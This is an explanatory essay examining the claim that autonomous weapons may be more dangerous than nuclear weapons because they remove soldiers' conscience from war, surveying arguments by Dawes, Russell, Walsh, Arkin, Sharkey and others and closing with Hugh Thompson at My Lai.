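# Could military robots be more dangerous than nuclear weapons because they remove human conscience from war?

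## The claim, its parts and the people who make it

Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that war has always needed people to do the killing, and that people can hesitate, show mercy or refuse, which machines will not do. They say that without this restraint, military robots could become more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

The argument is part of a dispute that began in earnest around 2013, when the campaign group Human Rights Watch started to press for a ban. Since 2014 governments have discussed the weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Much of the discussion there has been about accuracy, especially whether a machine can tell a civilian from a soldier. The claim about conscience is separate and in one way harder to answer, because a machine with sensors good enough to recognize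 every target correctly would still have no qualms about attacking them.

### Autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Defense Department adopted nearly the same words in a 2012 directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, which covers weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator." Governments have not agreed on a definition, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes different groups using the same term for different things. The American wording may also change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive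 within 90 days and a review every year after that.

Some details negotiated in Geneva bear directly on conscience. CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a person set its target parameters in advance. In a United Nations transcript of the group's September 2026 session, the chair adds that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon also fits if its users specify a category of targets and leave it to find them. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats the ability to select a target as the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon.

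People still write the software for such a system, describe its targets and launch it, but they do not make each decision to attack. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a prominent advocate of a ban on autonomous weapons, compared them to chess programs in a 2022 essay. The programmers do not choose a chess program's moves, because it soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon likewise acts on what its camera detects, which the operator could not know at launch. The operator may therefore have scruples about launching the weapon, but not about the particular man who walks into view twenty minutes later.

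Specialists describe a person's role in an attack by its relation to a loop, the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gives the example of the Predator drone, which flies itself much of the time while a soldier decides whether to fire a missile (*Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*, an extract from his 2018 book, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs). A human *on* the loop can only supervise the weapon and stop it. Ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles often work this way, since a crew would have no time to approve each shot. A human *out of* the loop has no part in the attack. The American definition of autonomous weapons includes those with a human on the loop, so "autonomous" does not always mean that nobody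 is watching, and a supervisor can still show mercy if there is enough time to stop the attack.

This kind of restraint, which comes from people who can hesitate, show mercy or refuse, is a moral check on force. It overlaps with the law of war (also called international humanitarian law), the treaties and customs that protect civilians and limit attacks, but is distinct from it. One of the law's main rules, distinction, forbids attacks on civilians and the use of weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. But the law generally permits a soldier to shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep, so if he finds that he can't do it, his restraint is moral rather than legal.

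The comparison with nuclear weapons also involves deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, and escalation, the growth of a conflict into a more violent one. Escalation is inadvertent when no leader chose that outcome. In *Written Evidence (AIW0026)*, a 2023 submission to the British Parliament, Walsh illustrates inadvertent escalation with the stock market, where competing computer systems sometimes drive one another into a sudden crash. An exchange can halt trading and reverse the transactions, but nobody can undo the start of a war between autonomous weapons that face each other across a border.

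### Three places where conscience can act

Payne (2015), in *Stopping killer robots and other future threats*, relays a short passage from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that raises three worries. Governments might wage more wars if fewer of their soldiers died. Militaries might kill more if no individual had to bear the emotional burden. And tyrants could send machines against their own people when human soldiers refused to go. A new weapon could affect one of these risks without affecting the others.

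Leaders and voters decide whether to go to war at all. The moral check on this decision is a high threshold for war, meaning how much a government must stand to gain, or how little to lose, before it uses force. Autonomous weapons leave the decision with leaders and voters and change only what they stand to lose. It is also doubtful how much of their restraint comes from conscience. Critics tend to count both a president's moral reasons for holding back, such as dread of killing foreign civilians, and prudent ones, such as dread of the next election after a thousand military funerals.

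The machine most literally replaces the person who fires. So far, distance has not removed feeling from this role. Walsh notes that American drone pilots, who face no physical risk on a mission, suffer post-traumatic stress at rates similar to those of the air force's other pilots. This is evidence that drone pilots feel a burden, but hardly evidence that they hold back, since they went through with their missions.

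The obedience of soldiers and police also matters when a ruler orders them to act against their own population, because the ruler needs so many of them to comply. Walsh says that in the past, anyone who wanted to do harm on a large scale had to persuade an army to follow orders, and he thinks autonomous weapons would be ideal for suppressing civilians. This harm may involve no war between states. A regime that can never lose the loyalty of its troops might last for generations, and counting deaths in battle would leave out most of the harm it did.

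### Four premises

Put as an argument, the claim needs four things to be true.

1. Conscience does restrain the use of force.
2. Autonomous weapons remove that restraint, and nothing of equal strength takes its place.
3. The loss brings more wars, or worse ones.
4. The added harm exceeds that of nuclear weapons.

Someone can accept most of this and still reject the conclusion. Soldiers may spare people whom machines would kill, and wars may become crueler without them, yet the extra deaths could still fall far short of those in a nuclear exchange. Autonomous weapons could also prove deadlier than nuclear ones simply because there were so many of them, even if no soldier's conscience had ever saved anybody. Robots would then be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but not because they had removed conscience from war.

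Defenders of the weapons most strongly dispute the idea that nothing replaces the missing restraint. Walsh, who wants a ban, fairly summarizes their case that the machines never tire, obey every order to the letter and commit no atrocities. Later in the same text he warns that they "will not hesitate to commit atrocities, even genocide". Both the military's hope and his warning assume perfect obedience. An obedient machine under lawful orders may well kill fewer people wrongly than a frightened or vengeful soldier would, but under murderous orders it is worse than any soldier who might have refused. So the answer depends a good deal on who gives the orders. Walsh calls the idea that robots could be more ethical than soldiers the "most interesting and challenging argument" on the other side. He replied in 2018 that nobody yet knew how to build a weapon that follows the law of war, and that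 an enemy could hack one that did.

American and British diplomats have made the related argument in Geneva that automatic target identification improves precision and so reduces the risk to civilians. Russell considers this perhaps the most serious argument in favor of the weapons, but he objects that it depends on armies using them much as they now use drones. If more parties use them, more often and in less clear-cut situations, civilian deaths could rise even as each strike becomes more accurate. This objection concerns the threshold for war, so better targeting software would not answer it.

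The comparison with nuclear weapons depends on what "dangerous" means. The worst nuclear war has not happened, so its danger is a probability multiplied by an enormous loss. Critics see some danger of this kind in autonomous weapons too, but they also expect steady losses from wars that would otherwise have been shorter or never started. Two people who agree on every fact could rank the weapons differently if one cares most about the worst case and the other about the likely total loss.

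### Dawes's four dangers

In 2021, the human rights scholar James Dawes gave one of the fullest statements of the claim in *An autonomous robot may have already killed people*. The rest of the title is about how such weapons "could be more destabilizing than nukes". He sees four dangers.

Dawes starts with the risk that the weapon will mistake a 12-year-old with a toy gun for a hostile soldier. He grants that people make such mistakes too, but he worries that one targeting algorithm, running across a continent, would repeat the same mistake everywhere at once. He compares this to what the weapons analyst Paul Scharre calls a runaway gun, which keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. A gunner can break the ammunition belt or point the barrel somewhere safe, but an autonomous weapon has no gunner to do this. The software can also make mistakes without malfunctioning. Dawes cites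 a neural network for Pittsburgh hospitals that found that asthma *lowers* the risk from pneumonia. He adds that when such systems err, their makers often cannot tell why, which makes the error hard to correct.

Two of the dangers he describes concern the spread of these weapons. He expects a cheap equivalent of the Kalashnikov rifle that is easy to buy and almost impossible to keep from terrorists. He also expects states to compete to build expensive, ever more devastating models, including some that carry chemical, biological or nuclear arms.

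Dawes argues that expensive, advanced autonomous weapons will make wars more frequent because they weaken people's concern for foreign civilians and for their own troops, which has prevented or shortened wars in the past. Concern for troops fades because fewer of them are at risk. He expects concern for foreign civilians to weaken because manufacturers will probably fit the weapons with "ethical governors", software meant to limit harm to bystanders, and governments will then cite this software to quiet moral protest. On this account, a more careful weapon could end up causing more wars because the public stops objecting to them. Dawes expects the effect to be strongest in wars on the soil of countries that lack the technology.

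The last danger is to the law of war, which depends on courts being able to hold somebody responsible. A prosecutor must prove both a guilty act and a guilty mind, and Dawes thinks soldiers are too far removed from a machine's unpredictable choices for a prosecutor to do so. This would create an accountability gap, in which no person could fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing. Russell reports that defenders see no new gap, because the law already deals with criminal intent and criminal negligence in the people who launch an attack.

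Dawes asserts that the two concerns have restrained governments in the past, but he doesn't measure how much, and his main example partly counts against him. He asks readers to imagine the instability caused by Soviet and American interventions during the Cold War, multiplied. But those governments sent human soldiers, at risk to their lives, so the restraint didn't prevent those interventions. Dawes also claims that it shortens wars. It may have shortened some of these, but that is harder to check.

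His nuclear comparison is also narrower than the title suggests. He warns that errors could one day destroy whole cities. But he mostly argues that autonomous weapons would make the existing nuclear balance less stable, because a state that feared a rival's sudden advantage might strike first, and because the new weapons might carry nuclear warheads themselves. If so, much of the danger from robots is nuclear danger, and it makes little sense to ask which is greater.

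### Who asserts which half

Elsewhere, the two halves of the claim tend to come from different people. Human Rights Watch (2015) states the half about conscience: "Compassion is a key check on the killing of other human beings." UN Secretary-General António Guterres makes a similar moral case. *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped* (Hale, 2026) reports that he called the weapons "morally repugnant" and insisted that decisions over life and death stay with humans. A person can hold these views without ranking the weapons against nuclear ones.

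The ranking comes from Russell. Fortson, who interviewed him for the *Times* of London around the time of his book *Human Compatible*, quotes him as saying that autonomous weapons are "much more dangerous than nuclear weapons". His reason was that two people in a truck could launch millions of them. He added that most people would agree machines should not decide to kill, but he did not base the comparison on that.

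Russell's view of the argument from compassion is not entirely clear. In the 2022 essay he recalls the email from Human Rights Watch that drew him into the subject in 2013. It warned that robots would lack "human compassion, which can provide an important check on the killing of civilians". He mentions his "initial confusion", understandably, since the organization had spent four decades investigating atrocities by humans. He was blunter in a 2023 interview with Zeta Alpha, a technology company. He said he had written back that he didn't really agree with the organization's arguments but supported a ban anyway, because the weapons would end up as weapons of mass destruction. He singled out the argument that robots cannot tell civilians from fighters, which he saw as a solvable problem, but he never names compassion as the point he rejects. He says in the essay that morality and honor alone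 would not sway the governments that matter, so he appealed to their self-interest instead. That is a judgment about what persuades governments, and he also says that moral simplicity helped the bans on chemical and biological weapons work.

His confusion is still a fair challenge to anyone who thinks conscience restrains force. Human Rights Watch has documented many occasions when it didn't. Such records cannot settle the matter, because nobody documents the massacres that soldiers chose not to commit.

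Walsh asserts both parts of the claim but supports them separately. He writes that robots will not hesitate as humans do, and that autonomous weapons are "more troubling, in some respects, than nuclear weapons". His reason for the comparison is that a nuclear bomb requires fissile material, skilled physicists and the resources of a state, while an autonomous weapon requires none of these. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute, which funded Russell's short film on the subject, lists mass destruction and a lower barrier to conflict as separate reasons in *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped*.

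The two halves of the claim, scale and conscience, are linked by the number of people a weapon needs. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) observes that a million rifles kill on a large scale only if a million soldiers carry them. It treats those soldiers as a logistical burden because they need support and medical care, but they might also refuse to fight. A weapon that replaces them also removes the need for their consent, which is probably the best reason to consider scale and conscience in one argument. This doesn't clearly make robots more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because a nuclear strike needs very few people too. Dawes himself complains of the US president's "minimally constrained authority" to order one.

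## Philosophical arguments about conscience and killing by machine

Philosophers, lawyers and campaigners give several reasons why people rather than machines should do the killing in war. Some are predictions that more civilians will die if machines do it. Others would apply even if machines killed fewer people than soldiers do. Only the predictions can show that robots are dangerous in the way nuclear weapons are. The two kinds of argument are easy to confuse because the same campaigners often make both.

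### Compassion and the freedom not to fire

Campaigners have argued since 2012 that human feeling protects civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), the fullest version of this argument, says that most people resist killing so strongly that some soldiers die before they can overcome it. The report argues that this resistance protects people whom soldiers may not lawfully attack, such as civilians and wounded or surrendering fighters. Machines feel no such resistance, so an army that replaces its soldiers with machines removes that protection.

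Historians dispute how strong the resistance to killing is, and the claim that it protects civilians is partly a guess. The studies behind it looked mainly at soldiers' reluctance to kill enemy fighters, and Human Rights Watch calls it reasonable to assume that soldiers are even more reluctant to kill bystanders. That is probably true of a calm soldier who recognizes a bystander, but soldiers also kill civilians out of fear or anger, or because they mistake them for the enemy. Human Rights Watch concedes that a weapon without fear or anger has some merit. Its argument holds only if compassion saves more people than fear and anger kill, and the organization does not try to compare the two.

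Compassion also has an uncertain place in the law. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that Human Rights Watch's 2012 report had blurred the distinction between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and the unlawful use of lawful weapons. Rifles also lack compassion, but the law allows them and prohibits shooting the wrong people with them.

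Human Rights Watch appeals to the Martens Clause, a passage in the law of war that protects people through the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. The Red Cross interprets humanity as requiring compassion. The clause also helped persuade governments to ban blinding lasers in advance. Critics answer that it only fills gaps in the law, and that such gaps are rare. In 2025 Human Rights Watch granted that the right to life does not specifically require compassion, though compassion makes it easier for a police officer or soldier to use no more force than necessary.

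In *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus values soldiers' ability to hold back, and his argument does not depend on how often they do. A soldier with a lawful target in his sights may still decide not to shoot, out of pity or because the death would achieve nothing, while a machine, once launched, will attack whatever fits its programmed instructions. One objection is that the same freedom lets a soldier murder prisoners. Leveringhaus could accept this and still prefer a war in which mercy is possible, but he would then need to say how many victims of soldiers' crimes he would tolerate to preserve that possibility.

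Soldiers' freedom to refuse orders matters more when their country's leader is the danger. The philosopher Matthew Beard treats soldiers' consciences as a safeguard against reckless leaders, much as Walsh does when he warns of machines that suppress civilians. This safeguard works only if soldiers refuse bad orders more readily than good ones. An army that despises a minority may willingly massacre it and refuse an order to protect it.

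### Arkin's case for robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army has helped fund, draws the opposite conclusion from the role of human feeling in war. His 2010 paper, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives six reasons why robots might one day follow the law of war better than soldiers do.

Arkin's most persuasive argument for military robots is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether someone in a doorway is armed may shoot first, because waiting could kill him. A robot can wait until it is clear, and if the person is armed, the army loses a machine. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than human eyes and ears, including radar that works through walls, and to combine reports from many sources faster than a person could.

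Arkin also argues that robots would feel no fear, anger or frustration, and would be free of "scenario fulfillment", a failing in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He cites the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case where this failing probably played a part. His last reason is that a robot serving alongside soldiers could record and report their crimes, which might deter some of them.

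Arkin expects robots only to behave better than soldiers, not perfectly. He thinks soldiers set a low standard, and cites evidence that includes a grim official survey of American troops in Iraq. A few years later, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he added that if robots met this standard, there might be a moral duty to use them. He noted that Human Rights Watch had itself called using precision-guided bombs in cities a moral imperative, and he found it inconsistent to demand a ban on robots before anyone had tested whether they would protect civilians better.

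He was more cautious than his critics sometimes suggest. He thought robots could outperform soldiers, but "not soon and not easily", and only on narrow missions in wars between states. He supported a moratorium on deployment but opposed an outright ban as premature.

His best reason also applies to remote-controlled drones, whose pilots are in no danger and can wait as patiently as a robot, so it supports autonomy less than it seems to. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that a weapon can be precise while a person still decides when to fire. Autonomy itself adds speed, the ability to work without a radio link, and freedom from emotion. Arkin's case for removing the person therefore depends heavily on the claim that emotion does more harm than good, which the argument from compassion denies.

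### Software that vetoes attacks

The "ethical governors" that worry Dawes are Arkin's idea. He took the name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out. The process works roughly as follows.

1. The weapon's main software finds a target, estimates how certain it is that the target is an enemy, and proposes an attack. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the attack stops there.
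2. The governor compares the proposal with a list of prohibitions. These come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, the military's own orders about when its forces may fire. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. The governor then looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to destroy enemy convoys. Without one, the weapon does not fire.
4. Starting with the most effective weapon on board, the software tries out different places to release it and picks the one that would do the least harm. If that is still too much harm for a target of such importance, it tries a weaker weapon, and if none will do, it cancels the attack.

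The governor forbids attacks by default. It permits one only if every active prohibition is false and at least one active obligation is true.

Arkin and his colleagues tested a prototype on a simulated drone that hunted enemy forces. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the soldiers were in a cemetery and the drone's rules protected cultural landmarks. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The software found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

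The software accepted those possible deaths because it used a table that ranked targets from one to five in military importance and set how much civilian harm each rank could justify. Arkin's team invented the values for the demonstration. In a real war, somebody would have to choose them, deciding in advance how many civilian deaths an attack on a convoy could justify.

Many critics think the design fails here. The law calls an attack disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. In *Killing Made Easy* (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that no known measure can compare the two. A computer needs an exact specification, but nobody can state the value of killing an insurgent in units that also apply to the life of a child. Human Rights Watch adds that the legal test is what a "reasonable military commander" would have done,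 and cites the Red Cross, which describes such judgments as a matter of "common sense and good faith".

But human commanders have no such measure either. Sharkey himself says that they make these decisions almost daily and that their estimates are subjective. A table at least puts the estimate in writing, where a lawyer can challenge it before anyone dies. The better objection is that the table may be out of date. Human Rights Watch stresses that proportionality depends on conditions at the moment of the attack. A bridge with great military value at dawn may have none by noon if the enemy has already retreated across it, but a table from the night before would still assign it the old value. So people have to make the judgment, and the dispute is over how long before the attack they can make it.

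Sharkey also doubted that any list of if-then rules could cover the situations a robot would meet in a war among civilians. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued more generally that no list of rules can capture moral judgment, so a machine that runs on rules cannot have it. Both objections apply well to Arkin's governor but less well to current AI, which learns from examples and does not need a programmer to define "civilian". However, the main attraction of Arkin's design was that people could read its rules beforehand to see what it would do, and they cannot do that with current AI.

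### A fighter who may be surrendering

Suppose an enemy fighter with a wounded leg crawls out of a trench. His rifle lies beside him. He raises one hand, but the other is out of sight. The law of war forbids attacks on people who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of the fight, but it is not yet clear that either applies to him.

Critics of the weapons would rather the man at the trench met a soldier. A soldier can read his face and voice, may recognize terror from having felt it, and may spare him before the law requires it. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) relays a similar example from opponents of the weapons, in which a soldier spares a man who looks about to surrender, while a robot follows its order and kills him. Writing about the police, Human Rights Watch adds that people may not know how to behave in front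 of a machine, and that it might mistake their fear for a threat. The same could happen to the man at the trench, since it is not obvious what gesture a drone would recognize as surrender.

Arkin would rather the man with the hidden hand faced a robot than a soldier. The soldier may have lost a friend that morning, and he knows the hand could hold a grenade. If he fires, he will probably believe that he had to. The robot has no friend to avenge and can risk being wrong about the grenade, so it can wait until it sees the hand. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, Arkin's governor software reclassifies him as a noncombatant and calls friendly troops to take him prisoner.

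The step works only if the software recognizes a surrender, which Arkin listed among the unsolved problems, and if troops are close enough to come. Horowitz says that weapons unable to take prisoners properly would violate a basic principle of just war, and that responsible militaries would therefore not use them where people might surrender. His reassurance applies only to responsible militaries.

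The answer changes if the man is still holding his rifle and has not surrendered, but is plainly too exhausted to use it. The law probably allows an attack. A soldier might let him crawl away, whereas a robot programmed to attack enemy fighters would kill him. Its designers could add a rule to spare people in his condition. Leveringhaus might still regret that nobody had chosen to spare this man, though he would survive either way. A more practical worry is that whoever wrote the rule could delete it, and every robot in the army would stop sparing people on the same day.

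Suppose a commander orders his forces to take no prisoners, which is a war crime. Some soldiers would refuse, some would quietly let prisoners go, and others would obey. Robots with a working governor would all refuse, but they would all obey if someone had switched off the relevant rule.

### Dignity and the right reasons

Some critics would object even if the robot handled the surrender perfectly. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, told its Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death. Heyns (2017) later called killing by such machines "death by algorithm". He argued that a robot's autonomy is not comparable to human autonomy, which many philosophers see as the basis of our ability to act as free moral agents. Horowitz quotes a related claim by Peter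 Asaro, a philosopher of technology, that justice "cannot be delegated to automated processes".

The argument from dignity starts from the premise that every human life has a worth that demands respect. Someone who decides to kill can respect that worth only if they understand what a life is and what its loss means. A machine understands neither, so it cannot kill anyone with respect, however lawful the target. Greater accuracy would not change this, and Human Rights Watch said in 2025 that its concerns about dignity would remain even if the weapons "could feasibly make no errors in outcomes", as Common Dreams reported.

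Horowitz replies that this may romanticize war. He asks why a quick death from a machine's bullet is worse than being bludgeoned or burned to death by a person, or blown up by a cruise missile. Nearly 60,000 British soldiers became casualties on the first day of the Somme in 1916, many of them hit by gunners who never saw them. If dignity requires the killer to consider each victim, most killing in modern war has violated it. A defender of the argument can accept this and still object to another violation, but autonomous weapons then seem to continue an old wrong.

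Protecting dignity can also conflict with protecting civilians. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, flies around until it detects an enemy radar and then crashes into it, even if the radar is on top of a school. Horowitz imagines a more advanced weapon that could detect that a radar was on a hospital and call off the attack. This weapon would be better at sparing civilians, but it would also leave more of the decision to the machine, so someone who cares mainly about dignity might prefer the cruder one.

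Purves, Jenkins and Strawser offer a different explanation of what is wrong with killing by machine. A soldier who kills only lawful targets still acts badly if he does it out of racial hatred, because we expect people who kill in war to do so for the right reasons. A machine does not act for moral reasons, so its killings would be deficient in this one respect even if it chose the same targets as a good soldier, or better ones. The argument allows that the machines might save enough lives to outweigh this defect.

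Horowitz considers a similar argument, that machines cannot meet just war theory's requirement of right intention because they have no intentions. He answers that this would also rule out many guided weapons, which use computers to find their targets and have spared a great many civilians. Presumably nobody wants to return to the unguided bombs of the Second World War. Critics can respond that a person with intentions chose the guided bomb's target. But a person also launches an autonomous weapon for some purpose. Like an artillery shell, the weapon itself has no reason for killing a particular victim.

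### Who answers for a wrongful killing

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, made the best-known argument about the accountability gap. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. When an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, responsibility could fall on the programmer, the commander or the machine. The programmer may have been unable to foresee the situation, and the commander could not predict what the weapon would do. Nobody can punish a machine, as Sharkey illustrates by imagining a threat to break the door off his washing machine if it leaves stains. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use the weapon if none of the three can fairly be held responsible for the death.

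Existing law might not fill the gap. Commanders are liable if they knew or should have known about a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. But this doctrine requires a crime, and Human Rights Watch points out that a robot cannot commit one because it has no state of mind. Victims would also have trouble suing for compensation, because the US government is generally immune from suits over its weapons in foreign combat, as are contractors who built the weapons to its specifications.

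Horowitz says part of the trouble comes from treating the weapon as an agent when it is a tool. Whoever launches it still has a duty to make sure, as far as anyone can predict, that it will behave properly. A military could hold commanders responsible for what their robots do. That would be unfair to a commander whose robot malfunctioned, but it would give all commanders a strong reason to use robots only where they trusted them. He also notes that accountability is already inconsistent. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft, and nobody was held personally responsible.

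In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller deny that a responsibility gap would make the weapons wrong. Engineers build a bridge to an accepted standard of safety, which still leaves a small chance that it will fall. If it does, it may be nobody's fault, and it was still right to build the bridge. Simpson and Müller think the same could be true of a robot that sometimes kills the wrong person, as long as the weapon distributes risk fairly, especially to civilians. On their view, governments must therefore regulate how companies design and build such weapons.

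This is a good answer for accidents, but punishment also deters. A commander who expects no trial has one less reason to be careful, whatever his conscience tells him. Horowitz also sees a serious risk that people would stop feeling responsible for casualties if software planned whole operations, though he thought in 2016 that militaries were unlikely to give up so much control. But even Human Rights Watch accepts that a commander who deploys a robot in order to kill civilians is directly responsible for the crime. The gap therefore covers accidents and perhaps carelessness, but not deliberate killings, which include the largest massacres in history.

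In many real cases, it is still fairly easy to find somebody to blame. In the Jacobin interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow discusses a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians that summer. The *New York Times* had described the drone as fully autonomous. Sparrow was not sure, because a person had chosen gas tanks as its targets and fired it toward a particular service station. If he is right, whoever chose the service station is about as responsible as a gunner would be.

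### The duty to spare one's own soldiers

Strawser, who helped to write the argument from right reasons, also made a well-known argument for military robots. *Moral Predators* (2010) defends a principle of unnecessary risk, which holds that a commander with a good goal should not expose soldiers to lethal danger if a safer method would achieve the goal equally well and do no other wrong. For example, an officer with a robot available would need a good reason to send a soldier to defuse a bomb by hand. Strawser applied the principle to remote-controlled drones and concluded that armies are often obliged to use them.

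Even opponents of autonomous weapons tend to accept the principle. Sharkey says commanders have a moral responsibility to protect their soldiers, and that robots have saved many of them from roadside bombs. But he shares Dawes's worry that governments will go to war more readily when fewer of their soldiers are at risk. American politicians use the term "Dover test", after the Delaware air base where soldiers' coffins arrive, for how much the number of dead will hurt a government at the next election. Sharkey thinks the test has been a major restraint on American military action since the Vietnam War, and that robots would make it easy to pass.

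Another reason to doubt that such a war would be free of risk, he argues, is that enemies who cannot reach any soldiers may attack civilians in the stronger country. He also observes that people who say robots save lives usually mean the lives on their own side.

One can accept both Strawser's principle and Sharkey's worry because they concern different decisions. The principle assumes a good goal, so it applies to how a commander fights a war that is already justified. The worry is that governments will start more wars that are not justified. Rejecting robots for this reason alone would mean keeping soldiers in danger so that politicians stay careful, which would be hard to explain to a soldier's parents, though they might also prefer an army that fights fewer wars. Horowitz notes that artillery and air power once raised the same fear. He doubts that autonomous weapons create new problems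 about the justice of going to war, except for the risk that leaders will come to think unjust wars require no sacrifice. That exception covers most of what the critics are worried about.

The duty also supports autonomy less directly than it supports drones, because a pilot thousands of miles from the battlefield is already safe. Autonomy protects more soldiers only where remote control fails or is too slow. Sparrow tells Jacobin that jamming in Ukraine can make it impossible to keep a person in the loop, so some drones there chase a target on their own once an operator has designated it. The other main attraction for armies, according to Sharkey, is that one soldier can launch many autonomous robots but cannot steer several at once. This saves money and personnel, but it does not obviously save lives.

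### Machines that refuse orders

Walsh's warning about atrocities depends on machines being obedient, but Arkin's governor is designed to make a machine refuse some orders. If an officer ordered an attack on a hospital, a working governor would block it, and no threat or appeal to loyalty would change the result. A machine could in principle refuse such orders, but experiments are needed to find out how reliably real AI systems do.

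The harder problem is that a governor only checks a target and its surroundings against a list. It cannot detect that the whole war is an act of aggression, or that a government has falsely classified a town's striking miners as armed insurgents in the data it uses. A soldier from the town might know the classification is false because some of the miners are his cousins. Such a machine would probably be good at preventing the crimes that soldiers commit in fear or rage, but much worse at preventing crimes that a government plans.

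Somebody must also write the list and keep control of it. In Arkin's design, the law of war is stored in a permanent memory that nobody can change without special two-key permission. The rules for each mission are separate and easier to alter, and the format allows operator overrides. Requiring two keys would stop a rogue officer but not a dictator who appoints both keyholders.

A dispute in early 2026 showed how little a government may tolerate a manufacturer acting as an independent conscience. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the AI company Anthropic drew a red line at fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the company be labeled a "supply chain risk" and soon signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, which agreed to "any lawful use" of its products. Those terms still exclude unlawful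 orders, but the customer's own lawyers would usually decide which orders are lawful.

Commanders have reasons to dislike robots that can refuse orders. Arkin lists the military's possible reluctance among the objections to his proposal, though he believes there are good answers to all of them. A mistaken refusal during a battle could get soldiers killed. Enemies would also learn the robots' rules and exploit them, for example by camping in cemeteries if drones never attack them. Sharkey worries about the reverse, in which an enemy places weapons on the roof of a school to provoke an attack on it. Robots that reported soldiers' crimes might also be unpopular, and Arkin mentions that they could affect squad cohesion.

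Competition would add to the pressure. John Canning, an engineer quoted by Sharkey who worked on armed robots for the US Navy, feared that other countries would copy the technology without the same moral safeguards. Generals whose robots sometimes refused orders would then face an enemy whose robots never did, and would soon ask for the overrides.

A government could in principle limit its own power by building armed robots whose rules nobody could change. That would protect people from a later dictator, but nobody could correct the robots if the rules turned out to be wrong, so few critics of autonomous weapons would feel safer.

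## Soldiers who refused orders and soldiers who obeyed

Robots can remove the restraint of conscience from war only if conscience restrains human soldiers. There are well-documented cases of soldiers who refused to take part in a massacre, and of others who could have refused but did not.

### Hugh Thompson at My Lai

On the morning of March 16, 1968, about 100 American soldiers landed at My Lai, a hamlet in South Vietnam, expecting to fight a Viet Cong battalion. The soldiers found women, children and old men, many of them cooking breakfast, and killed hundreds of them over the next few hours. The US Army later listed 347 dead. The Vietnamese government lists 504, including the victims in a neighboring hamlet. The military had already declared the whole province a "free-fire zone". Doug Linder writes in *An Introduction to the My Lai Courts-Martial* that by the end of 1967 most of the province's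 homes were in ruins and nearly 140,000 civilians were homeless.

Hugh Thompson, a 24-year-old pilot, was flying over the hamlet in a small observation helicopter with his gunner, Lawrence Colburn, and his crew chief, Glenn Andreotta. At first they assumed artillery had killed the people they saw on the ground. Then they marked a wounded young woman with smoke so that someone would help her, and watched an American captain walk up and shoot her. Thompson landed beside a ditch full of bodies and argued with Lieutenant William Calley, who outranked him and told him to mind his own business.

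Soon afterward Thompson saw American soldiers advancing on a group of fleeing villagers. He landed in the line of fire and told his crew to shoot if the soldiers attacked, and they pointed their guns at the troops (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2006). He then coaxed 11 people out of a bunker and persuaded the pilots of two gunships to fly them to safety. His radio reports that morning had achieved nothing, but when he went to headquarters and complained in person, the commander ordered the killing to stop. Senior officers also canceled similar operations against nearby villages.

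Hugh Thompson's intervention at My Lai is one of the clearest cases of a soldier's conscience acting as a check on killing. Thompson, a US Army helicopter pilot, saw from the air that something was wrong and intervened. He did not refuse an order to kill, since nobody had given him one. Armies now use drones for much of this aerial observation. A drone would have filmed the bodies, and somebody watching the film might have raised the alarm, but it could not have argued with Lieutenant Calley or persuaded frightened villagers to leave a bunker.

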